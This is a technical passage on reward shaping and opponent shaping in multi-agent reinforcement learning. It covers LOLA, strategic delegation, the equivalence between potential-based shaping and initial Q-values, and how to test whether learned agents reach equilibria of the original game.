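If the follower cannot observe the policy the leader has committed to, the agents are playing the simultaneous game, and the deduction again leaves the equilibria unchanged. But an agent can become a leader without announcing its policy. Garrido-Merchán points out that a training program creates a Stackelberg game when it trains one agent to convergence after each update of the other, which makes the slowly changing agent the leader. If both agents learn at the same rate, the program is solving the simultaneous game, which can have a different solution. A designer may therefore check an added term in one of these games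 while training agents in the other.

### Agents that shape each other's learning

Most learning agents treat the others' policies as fixed when they update their own. In *opponent shaping*, an agent instead chooses its updates partly for their effect on what the other agent will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA.

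Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be their expected returns. LOLA works as follows:

1. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will take one ordinary learning step, $\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
2. Agent 1 estimates its own return after that step as $V_1+(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$.
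3. It differentiates this estimate with respect to $\theta_1$, including the effect of $\theta_1$ on agent 2's step. (Foerster and colleagues ignore the effect of $\theta_1$ on $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$.)

With agent 1's own step size $\delta$, the update is

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

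Now add an others-only term $c(a_2)$ to agent 1's reward in a one-shot game. Its expected value $C(\theta_2)$ depends only on agent 2's policy. The first gradient therefore stays the same, since $\nabla_{\theta_1}C=0$. But the last term now contains $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1+\nabla_{\theta_2}C$, so the update changes by

$$\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}C\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

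The commitment game shows how much this can matter. Let the leader play U with probability $p$ and the follower play L with probability $q$, and treat these probabilities as the parameters. The expected returns are

$$V_1=1-p+2q,\qquad V_2=1-p-q+2pq.$$

An ordinary learner changes $p$ by $-\delta$ and so moves towards D. LOLA changes it by $\delta(-1+4\eta)$, because a higher $p$ gives the follower more reason to learn L. With $\eta=0.5$ the change is $+\delta$, towards U. Subtracting 2 whenever the follower plays L removes the $2q$ from $V_1$. This does not affect the ordinary learner's update, but the LOLA learner now also changes $p$ by $-\delta$ and moves towards D.

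LOLA resembles commitment because the two use similar gradients. Garrido-Merchán writes the gradient for a leader whose follower has finished learning. Its second part multiplies the follower's response by the derivative of the leader's reward with respect to the follower's parameters. LOLA replaces the finished response with one learning step. In both cases, an others-only term enters through that derivative. The term has no effect if the follower's response doesn't depend on the leader, for instance if the follower gains the same amount from switching actions whatever the leader does.

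An agent can also anticipate the other's next step without trying to influence it. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) splits the full gradient into this look-ahead part and a shaping part. In a one-shot game, an others-only term affects only the shaping part, because the look-ahead part depends on how $V_1$ varies with both agents' parameters together. Its method multiplies the shaping part by a factor between 0 and 1. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) explains that the method recalculates this factor at every step. The others-only term drops out only when the factor is zero.

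Foerster and colleagues found that ordinary learners usually ended up defecting in the infinitely repeated dilemma, while two LOLA learners arrived at something close to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move. But LOLA can move agents away from an equilibrium. In the original commitment game with $\eta=0.5$, it raises $p$ even when the agents are already at (D, R). *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* identifies the general problem, and *COLA* (2022) traces it to LOLA's assumption that each agent can shape its opponents without adapting to being shaped itself. So even with the reward unchanged, the resting points of a learning rule need not be the equilibria of the game.

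### Newer shaping methods

Later methods replace LOLA's single imagined step in various ways, but an others-only term still affects them.

Some methods train an agent over many episodes while its opponent keeps learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) does this for language models. It uses a decision problem whose state includes every agent's parameters and prompts, and the shaping agent plays through a series of opponent updates. Adding a reward term that depends only on the other agents' actions leaves the equilibria of a stochastic game unchanged if the agent cannot influence the state and the others do not react to its past actions. That guarantee does not apply here, because the shaping agent aims to influence the part of the state that holds the opponent's parameters.

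Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, train the learning rule itself. Their method, DUOS, maximises an agent's average return over a "lifetime" of 100 matches, with an update after each one. The training opponents include copies of the agent, ordinary learners and agents that almost always take the same action. Once trained, the rule needs only the agent's own experience and payoff table. It had the best average score in a tournament of five games, including a repeated dilemma with the payoffs used here. An others-only term changes both the return maximised in training and the payoff table the rule takes as input.

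When Lee and colleagues train agents against copies, they credit both agents with the average of their two returns. If the designer deducts 1 from each agent's reward whenever the other cooperates, agent 1's cooperation lowers agent 2's reward, and half of that loss counts against agent 1. Averaging therefore turns a term in agent 2's reward that depends only on agent 1's action into a direct penalty on agent 1 for cooperating.

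Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, avoid imagined learning steps altogether. An agent's *advantage* $A^i_t$ is how much better its return is after the joint action at time $t$ than on average in that state. Their method adjusts agent 1's policy using

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. If recent play has gone well for agent 1, it becomes more likely to take actions that benefit agent 2. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for more than two agents, which adds up the second part over all the others.

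Agent 1's past advantages depend on what agent 2 did, so an others-only term changes them. Suppose both agents choose each action with equal probability in the repeated dilemma, but can learn to react to the previous round. Agent 1 earns 2.25 on average and 3 from mutual cooperation, so a round of mutual cooperation has an advantage of 0.75, and the shaping part encourages agent 1 to cooperate again. If the designer deducts 1 whenever agent 2 cooperates, the advantage falls to 0.25. If the designer deducts 2, the advantage falls to −0.25, and the shaping part discourages agent 1 from cooperating after mutual cooperation.

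Duque and colleagues also state a theorem that their method preserves Nash equilibria, meaning that the shaping part of the update is zero when the agents are already at one. This holds when both agents play deterministically, because every advantage along the path of play is then zero, but it can fail when they randomise. In the game of chicken, for example, both agents earn 3 if they both swerve and 0 if they both go straight. If only one goes straight, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Choosing at random with equal probability in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game, worth 2 per round to each agent. After both have swerved, agent 1's past advantage is 1, and if agent 1 swerves again, agent 2 earns on average 1.5 more than usual. The product of these two advantages is positive, so the update makes agent 1 more likely to swerve after mutual swerving, which moves it away from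 the equilibrium.

### Changing a delegate's reward in public

A person or company that uses an agent to act on its behalf can gain from giving the agent a reward that differs from its own. Economists have studied this as *strategic delegation* since the 1980s. In the classic treatment, Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, the owners of two competing firms first choose how to pay their managers. The managers then compete, and each knows the other's contract. Each manager maximises a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue,

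$$O_i=\alpha_i\,(\text{profit})+(1-\alpha_i)\,(\text{sales}).$$

For example, suppose two firms choose how much to produce, each unit costs 4, and the price is 16 minus total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose the first owner announces $\alpha_1=1/4$. Its manager counts only a quarter of the production cost, as if each unit cost 1, and so produces more. The other manager knows this and cuts back. The outputs become 6 and 3, and the first firm's profit rises to 18, so an owner who cares only about profit does better by telling the manager to maximise something else.

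The second owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best weight given the other's choice, both set $\alpha=0.4$. Each firm then produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, less than it would earn if neither owner changed the manager's reward. The direction of the change depends on the market. Fershtman and Judd show that owners whose firms compete on price want to discourage sales, because a manager who sets a high price encourages the rival to raise its own.

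*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves that when owners have enough freedom in choosing contracts and the contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates.

These gains come from changing what the delegate will do, so a neutral change cannot produce them when the delegates play a single simultaneous round. Suppose the first owner deducts 1 from its manager's reward for every unit the *rival* sells. The manager's best output against any rival output stays the same, so the rival has no reason to react and both firms still produce 4. Fershtman and Judd similarly note that the manager's actual pay is $A_i+B_iO_i$, with $B_i>0$, and that the values of the constants $A_i$ and $B_i$ do not affect the manager's choices.

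The commitment game shows the same contrast. If the leader's owner publicly adds 2 to its delegate's reward for playing U, U becomes the delegate's better action in both columns. The follower then plays L, and the owner's original reward rises from 1 to 2. If the owner instead publicly subtracts 2 from the delegate's reward whenever the follower plays L, the delegate still plays D and the follower still plays R.

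In a single simultaneous round, an owner gains no advantage from secretly changing a delegate's reward, even if the change is non-neutral. If the rival cannot see the contract, changing it affects only the owner's own delegate, and at an equilibrium of the original game the owner cannot benefit from a change in that delegate's action alone. Fershtman and Judd argue that managers would presumably learn each other's incentives through repeated play, but they do not fully model repeated play because it has too many equilibria.

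In repeated play, publicly announcing an others-only term can give an agent's owner a strategic advantage. Suppose agent 1 has a discount factor of 0.45 and agent 2 has one of 0.6. Agent 1 is too impatient to sustain cooperation in the repeated dilemma, because its return is 5.45 from cooperating forever and 5.82 from defecting at once. Its owner then announces a bonus of 1 whenever agent 2 cooperates. The return from cooperating rises to 7.27 and the return from defecting to 6.82, so agent 1 will keep cooperating as long as agent 2 does. Agent 2 can rely on this, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. If the agents reach it, the owner's original reward rises from 1 to 3 per round, even though the bonus would not change the equilibria of a single round.

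### Which game to check

Any of these games can be rewritten as a one-shot game in which each agent chooses a complete strategy at the start. The one-shot theorem then applies to the larger payoff table, so an added term is neutral if its expected total depends only on the other agents' strategies. In the repeated dilemma, one of agent 2's strategies is to cooperate until agent 1 defects. The deduction then totals 2.5 if agent 1 keeps cooperating and 1 if it defects at once, so it depends on agent 1's own strategy. In the commitment game, one of the follower's strategies is to answer U with L and D with R. The leader then loses 2 with U and nothing with D.

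A designer therefore has to check neutrality in the game defined by all the strategies the agents can use. This game can be larger than the one the designer had in mind, because the agents' architecture and training may allow more strategies. For example, Duque and colleagues used recurrent networks for the repeated dilemma, so each agent's next action could depend on everything that had happened so far. If such agents play many rounds, checking the payoff table of a single round is not enough. Potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is still neutral in the larger games because it shifts an agent's return by the same constant whatever strategies the agents use.

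## Same equilibria, different learned behaviour

A neutral change keeps every equilibrium, but it can change which one the agents learn. In the delivery game, "both push" and "both rest" are equilibria with or without the potentials 0, 4 and 8. Suppose two agents have just started to learn, know nothing about later rewards, and push half the time. In the original game, pushing brings an immediate reward of −1 and resting brings 0, so both learn to rest. With shaping, pushing at the depot brings $-1+0.5\times3.6=0.8$ on average, while resting brings 0. At the halfway point, pushing averages −1.4 and resting averages −4. The agents therefore learn to push, and once both push reliably, neither has a reason to stop.

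With a single agent, this early push affects only the speed of learning, because standard algorithms find the optimal policy from any starting point if they explore enough. Several agents learning at once have no such guarantee. What each one learns first changes what the others experience, so the early push can change the behaviour the group settles on.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

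Q-learning, the algorithm in most of these experiments, stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state. After each step it updates the estimate by

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the bracket is the error. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial estimates and leaving the reward alone.

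The proof compares two learners. The first starts from $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards. The second starts from $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and receives only the original rewards.

1. Before any experience, neither learner has changed its estimates.
2. Suppose that both have so far changed their estimates by the same amounts, and both now experience the same step from $s$ to $s'$. The first learner's error includes $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ from the shaping reward.
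3. The second learner's error includes $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from its estimate for $s'$ and $-\Phi(s)$ from its estimate for $s$. The potential is the same for every action in $s'$, so it doesn't affect which action has the maximum.
4. The two errors are equal, so the two changes stay equal after every step.

In the delivery game with $\alpha=0.5$, suppose both agents push from halfway. A shaped learner that starts from zero has an error of $-1+3.2=2.2$ and raises its estimate from 0 to 1.1. A learner that starts from the potentials has an error of $-1+0.9\times8-4=2.2$ and raises its estimate from 4 to 5.1.

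In each state $s$, the second learner's estimate for every action is always higher by $\Phi(s)$. If the rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between estimates, both learners choose each action with the same probability. Such rules include the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate, and $\varepsilon$-greedy, which does the same but takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. Softmax, which makes an action more likely the higher its estimate, is another.

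Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents by including everyone's actions and rewards in each experience. The other agents respond only to what a learner does, so they respond the same way to a shaped learner as to one with different starting values. The group therefore has the same chance of reaching each outcome under either method.

The theorem behind this equivalence assumes that both learners have the same experiences, which is rarely true of two separate runs. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict because of this assumption, but it is weaker than it looks. After any shared history, the two learners are equally likely to take any given action next, so any whole run is also equally likely for both.

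Other limits matter more. The potential must be zero in final states, where the algorithm fixes the value at zero. Müller and Kudenko point out that if the potential changes during learning, no single set of starting values reproduces its effect. Wiewiora's proof also assumes a table with one entry per state and action. A neural network has no such entries to set, which is one reason to use shaping rather than starting values.

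### The coordination-game experiment

Devlin and Kudenko tested the effect on learning in Boutilier's coordination game, where the agents can earn 10 each by matching actions in $x_2$, lose 10 each by failing to match, or take a safe route worth 9. Both agents used Q-learning with $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration and $\gamma=1$. Devlin and Kudenko ran each condition 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

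The helpful potential was 5 in $x_1$, 10 in $x_2$ and 15 in $x_4$, which the agents reach if they match. The misleading potential had the 15 in $x_5$ instead, which they reach if they don't match.

| Added reward | Best equilibrium reached | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 72% | Mostly matching actions |
| **Helpful potential** | 100% | Matching actions |
| **Misleading potential** | 0% | Safe route |
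| **Bonuses that are not potential-based** | – | Different actions, losing 10 |

The misleading potential never made the agents settle on different actions, even though it gave that outcome the highest potential. This is probably because they first tried different actions, learned that $x_2$ led to losses, and found the safe route before learning to match.

Agents with the misleading potential converged after about 10,000 episodes, while agents without shaping took 29,000. An experimenter who measured only convergence speed would have counted the misleading potential as an improvement.

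The last group received bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_5$, and lost nothing for leaving them. Over an episode that returns to $x_1$, matching actions now earns 25, the safe route earns 14, and choosing different actions earns 35. Either agent would gain by switching away from a matched pair of actions, so the bonuses remove the old equilibria and create new ones.

This group's bonus for $x_5$ was 30, while the misleading potential there was only 15, so the two groups differed in the size of the added reward as well as its type. With a bonus of 15, choosing different actions would have earned 20, less than matching, and the best equilibria would have survived. A misleading potential of 30 would have made the comparison stricter.

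### Whether the potentials cancelled

Grześ used the same game to show that a potential in the final state can change the equilibria, assuming that play stops after two steps. But Devlin and Kudenko report 300,000 action choices in 100,000 episodes, or three per episode. The third step returns the agents to $x_1$ and subtracts the potential of the state they leave.

With the misleading potential, the returns under the two assumptions are:

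| Outcome | Original return | Shaped, two steps | Shaped, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match** | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| **Safe route** | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| **Different actions** | −10 | 0 | −10 |

With three steps, every route starts and ends in $x_1$, so the shaping rewards add up to zero. If the program instead set the potential to zero after the last step, all three returns would fall by 5, which is equally harmless.

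Even with two steps, the potential of 15 is too small to change which outcomes are equilibria, since that requires a potential above 18. The helpful potential would also have left the safe route as an equilibrium. Grześ's theoretical objection is correct, but it doesn't explain these results, which came from the agents choosing among equilibria that already existed.

### Social reward shaping in the repeated dilemma

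*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) reported an earlier experiment that used a potential to encourage cooperation in the repeated game. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 4 instead of 5. The agents remembered the previous round, so the game had four states, one for each pair of previous actions, and the potential could have a different value in each state.

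Babes and colleagues checked all sixteen deterministic policies with this memory. Three are subgame perfect when an agent plays against a copy of itself: always defecting, cooperating until somebody defects, and a policy called Pavlov. Pavlov cooperates if both agents chose the same action in the previous round and defects otherwise, so after a single defection both agents defect for one round and then cooperate again. Pavlov had by far the highest average reward of the three.

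They used Pavlov's state values as the potential. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no exploration, a state in which the agents have just agreed has value $3/(1-0.9)=30$. After a disagreement, both defect once and then cooperate, so that state has value $1+0.9\times30=28$. The potential therefore takes only two values, and it is 2 higher after agreement than after disagreement.

The learners used $\varepsilon=0.1$, and each pair played 40,000 rounds in each of 1,000 runs. One test opponent was an ordinary Q-learner that learned twice as fast as the agent under test, and the other always cooperated. The table gives average rewards over the last 5,000 rounds:

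| Agent | Against a Q-learner: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Against a constant cooperator: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.110 | 3.000 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.926 | 2.930 | 2.933 | 3.000 |
| **Q-learning** | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 | 3.965 |
| **Q-learning with the potential** | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 | 3.965 |

The potential made bad runs less common, but it hardly changed the median and slightly lowered the 75th percentile. Against a constant cooperator, the shaped agent still learned to defect. Tit-for-tat led the Q-learner to cooperate more reliably but could not exploit the constant cooperator.

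Babes and colleagues put the potential into the starting values, so the agents played for exactly the original rewards, and the improvement cannot have come from a change in the game. However, if the opponent learned too slowly, the shaped agent adapted to the opponent first and lost its advantage.

The method also needs a good equilibrium as its target. With the usual payoff of 5, defecting against a Pavlov player is worth $5+0.9\times28=30.2$, more than the 30 from cooperating, so Pavlov is no longer an equilibrium. Babes and colleagues note that the agents would then need to remember two rounds.

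### Plans that conflict

In a larger 2016 study, *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko generated potentials from plans. Two agents had to collect six flags spread over seven rooms and then reach an exit. Once both had arrived, each received 100 for every flag either had collected. A planning program supplied a list of steps such as "take flag A", and the potential rose with each step of the plan, up to 600.

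One group received joint plans that divided the flags between the agents. In another group, each agent received a plan made as if it were alone, so both plans covered all six flags. The agents would get in each other's way by the second flag.

Over 30 runs, every kind of shaping improved on no shaping. Agents with joint plans consistently learned to collect all six flags between them. With individual plans, agent 1 typically abandoned its plan and went straight to the exit, while agent 2 collected all six flags. The team still earned 600, but took longer to do so, so the discounted reward was lower.

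Devlin and Kudenko then raised all the starting estimates from 0 to 600, the highest possible reward. Trying an action lowered its estimate below those of untried actions, so the agents explored much more. Agents with individual plans sometimes found the same division of flags as agents with joint plans, though less often and more slowly. With twelve flags, learning took so long that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.

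Wiewiora's result implies that raising the starting estimates has the same effect as a neutral change of reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, the equivalent change is a constant potential of 600 that drops to zero at the end, which subtracts 6 from the reward at every step before the last and 600 at the last.

### The same potential with different starting values

Whether a potential helps therefore depends on the estimates it is added to. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed this with a single agent crossing a 25-by-25 grid. They used the optimal returns as the potential, so the shaped reward was zero for every optimal move and negative for every other move.

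This is the best guidance a potential can give, yet agents whose estimates all started at 1 or at −1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 made every untried action look better than a good one. Starting at −1 could make the first mediocre action look good enough to repeat. Agents that started at zero learned quickly but took a long time to become reliable, because untried actions looked exactly as good as optimal ones. Starting slightly below zero solved this. (The paper prints the value as 0.01, but its explanation requires −0.01.)

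These results occur because the first update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$, where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the starting value shared by all estimates. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend shifting the potential by a constant to suit the starting values. The shift must exclude final states, so it can make ending the episode look too good or too bad early in training.

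By the same reasoning, a potential may favour different equilibria in a game with several agents, depending on the starting values. Experimental results are therefore hard to interpret if only the potential is reported, without the starting values.

### Other neutral changes

Multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive number $k$ preserves its best responses, but many learning rules depend on the size of the rewards. In a basic policy-gradient method, it has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $k$. For a Q-learner with non-zero starting values, it has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and dividing the starting values by $k$, so doubling the rewards makes optimistic starting values half as large relative to the rewards.

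Softmax exploration is also sensitive to scale. Suppose two agents play the one-shot dilemma repeatedly without memory and choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is its average payoff. If the other agent cooperates with probability $p$, defecting earns $1+p$ more than cooperating, so the agents settle where

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{1+p}},$$

which gives about 23 percent cooperation. Multiplying both agents' rewards by 5 reduces this to less than 1 percent. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium throughout, but the first pair's behaviour might look like partial cooperation.

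Others-only terms affect the noise in the rewards. Suppose the column agent cooperates half the time. The row agent then earns 3 or 0 by cooperating and 5 or 1 by defecting, so defecting is better by 1.5 on average. A bonus of 10 whenever the column agent cooperates changes these payoffs to 13 or 0 and 15 or 1. The average difference is still 1.5, but the row agent needs about 15 times as many trials of each action to estimate that difference equally well, because the combined variance rises from 6.25 to 91.25.

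The right others-only term speeds up learning by reducing the variance of an agent's rewards. If the designer subtracts 3 from the row agent's reward whenever the column agent cooperates, cooperating always earns 0 and defecting earns 2 or 1, and the combined variance falls to 0.25. Difference rewards speed up learning in the same way.

A large bonus causes more trouble when the opponent's behaviour changes. If the column agent has always defected and then starts to cooperate, the row agent earns 13 the next time it cooperates, while its estimate for defecting is still 1. Cooperation will look better until the row agent defects again and receives 15.

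### Testing for deviations under the original rewards

When agents do better after a reward change, the experimenter should report whether they reached a better equilibrium of the original game or are playing a different game. Returns measured in the original rewards can rise in both cases. If both agents in the dilemma receive the sum of rewards, they cooperate and each earns 3 instead of 1 in the original rewards, but either could gain 2 more by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game.

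The experimenter can check the learned policies directly:

1. Stop all learning and record each agent's return under its *original* reward.
2. Choose one agent, hold the others' policies fixed, and find the best policy for that agent under its original reward. In a small game the experimenter can calculate this exactly. In a large one, a new learner can search for it.
3. Record how much the agent gains, and repeat for every agent.
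4. Do the same under the changed rewards.

| Gain under original rewards | Gain under changed rewards | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | **None** | An equilibrium of both games |
| **Some** | **None** | An equilibrium that the change created |
| **None** | **Some** | An original equilibrium that the change removed |
| **Some** | **Some** | No equilibrium of either game |

The first row doesn't prove that the two games have all the same equilibria. To look for equilibria that the change removed, the experimenter can take policies learned under the original rewards and test them under the changed ones. A new learner's search gives only a lower bound on the possible gain, so finding no improvement is weaker evidence than calculating the gain.

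With a table-based learner and a fixed potential, the experimenter can also check the source of an improvement by adding the potential to the starting values and training on the original rewards. If the improvement remains, it came from the learning process. Results should also include the share of runs that ended at each outcome, since an average can hide a change like the one Babes and colleagues found in their worst runs.

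The details of the test matter for the safe route in the coordination game. This route is an equilibrium only if agent 2 would randomise in $x_2$. With exploration switched off, a Q-learner normally has one preferred action in each state, so the learned policies fail the test under both the original and the shaped rewards.

If agent 2 keeps exploring by taking a random action 10 percent of the time, agent 1 can match it in only 95 percent of episodes. Going to $x_2$ is then worth $0.95\times10-0.05\times10=9$, the same as the safe route, and with more exploration the safe route is better. The experimenter therefore has to say whether the agents were still exploring during the test.
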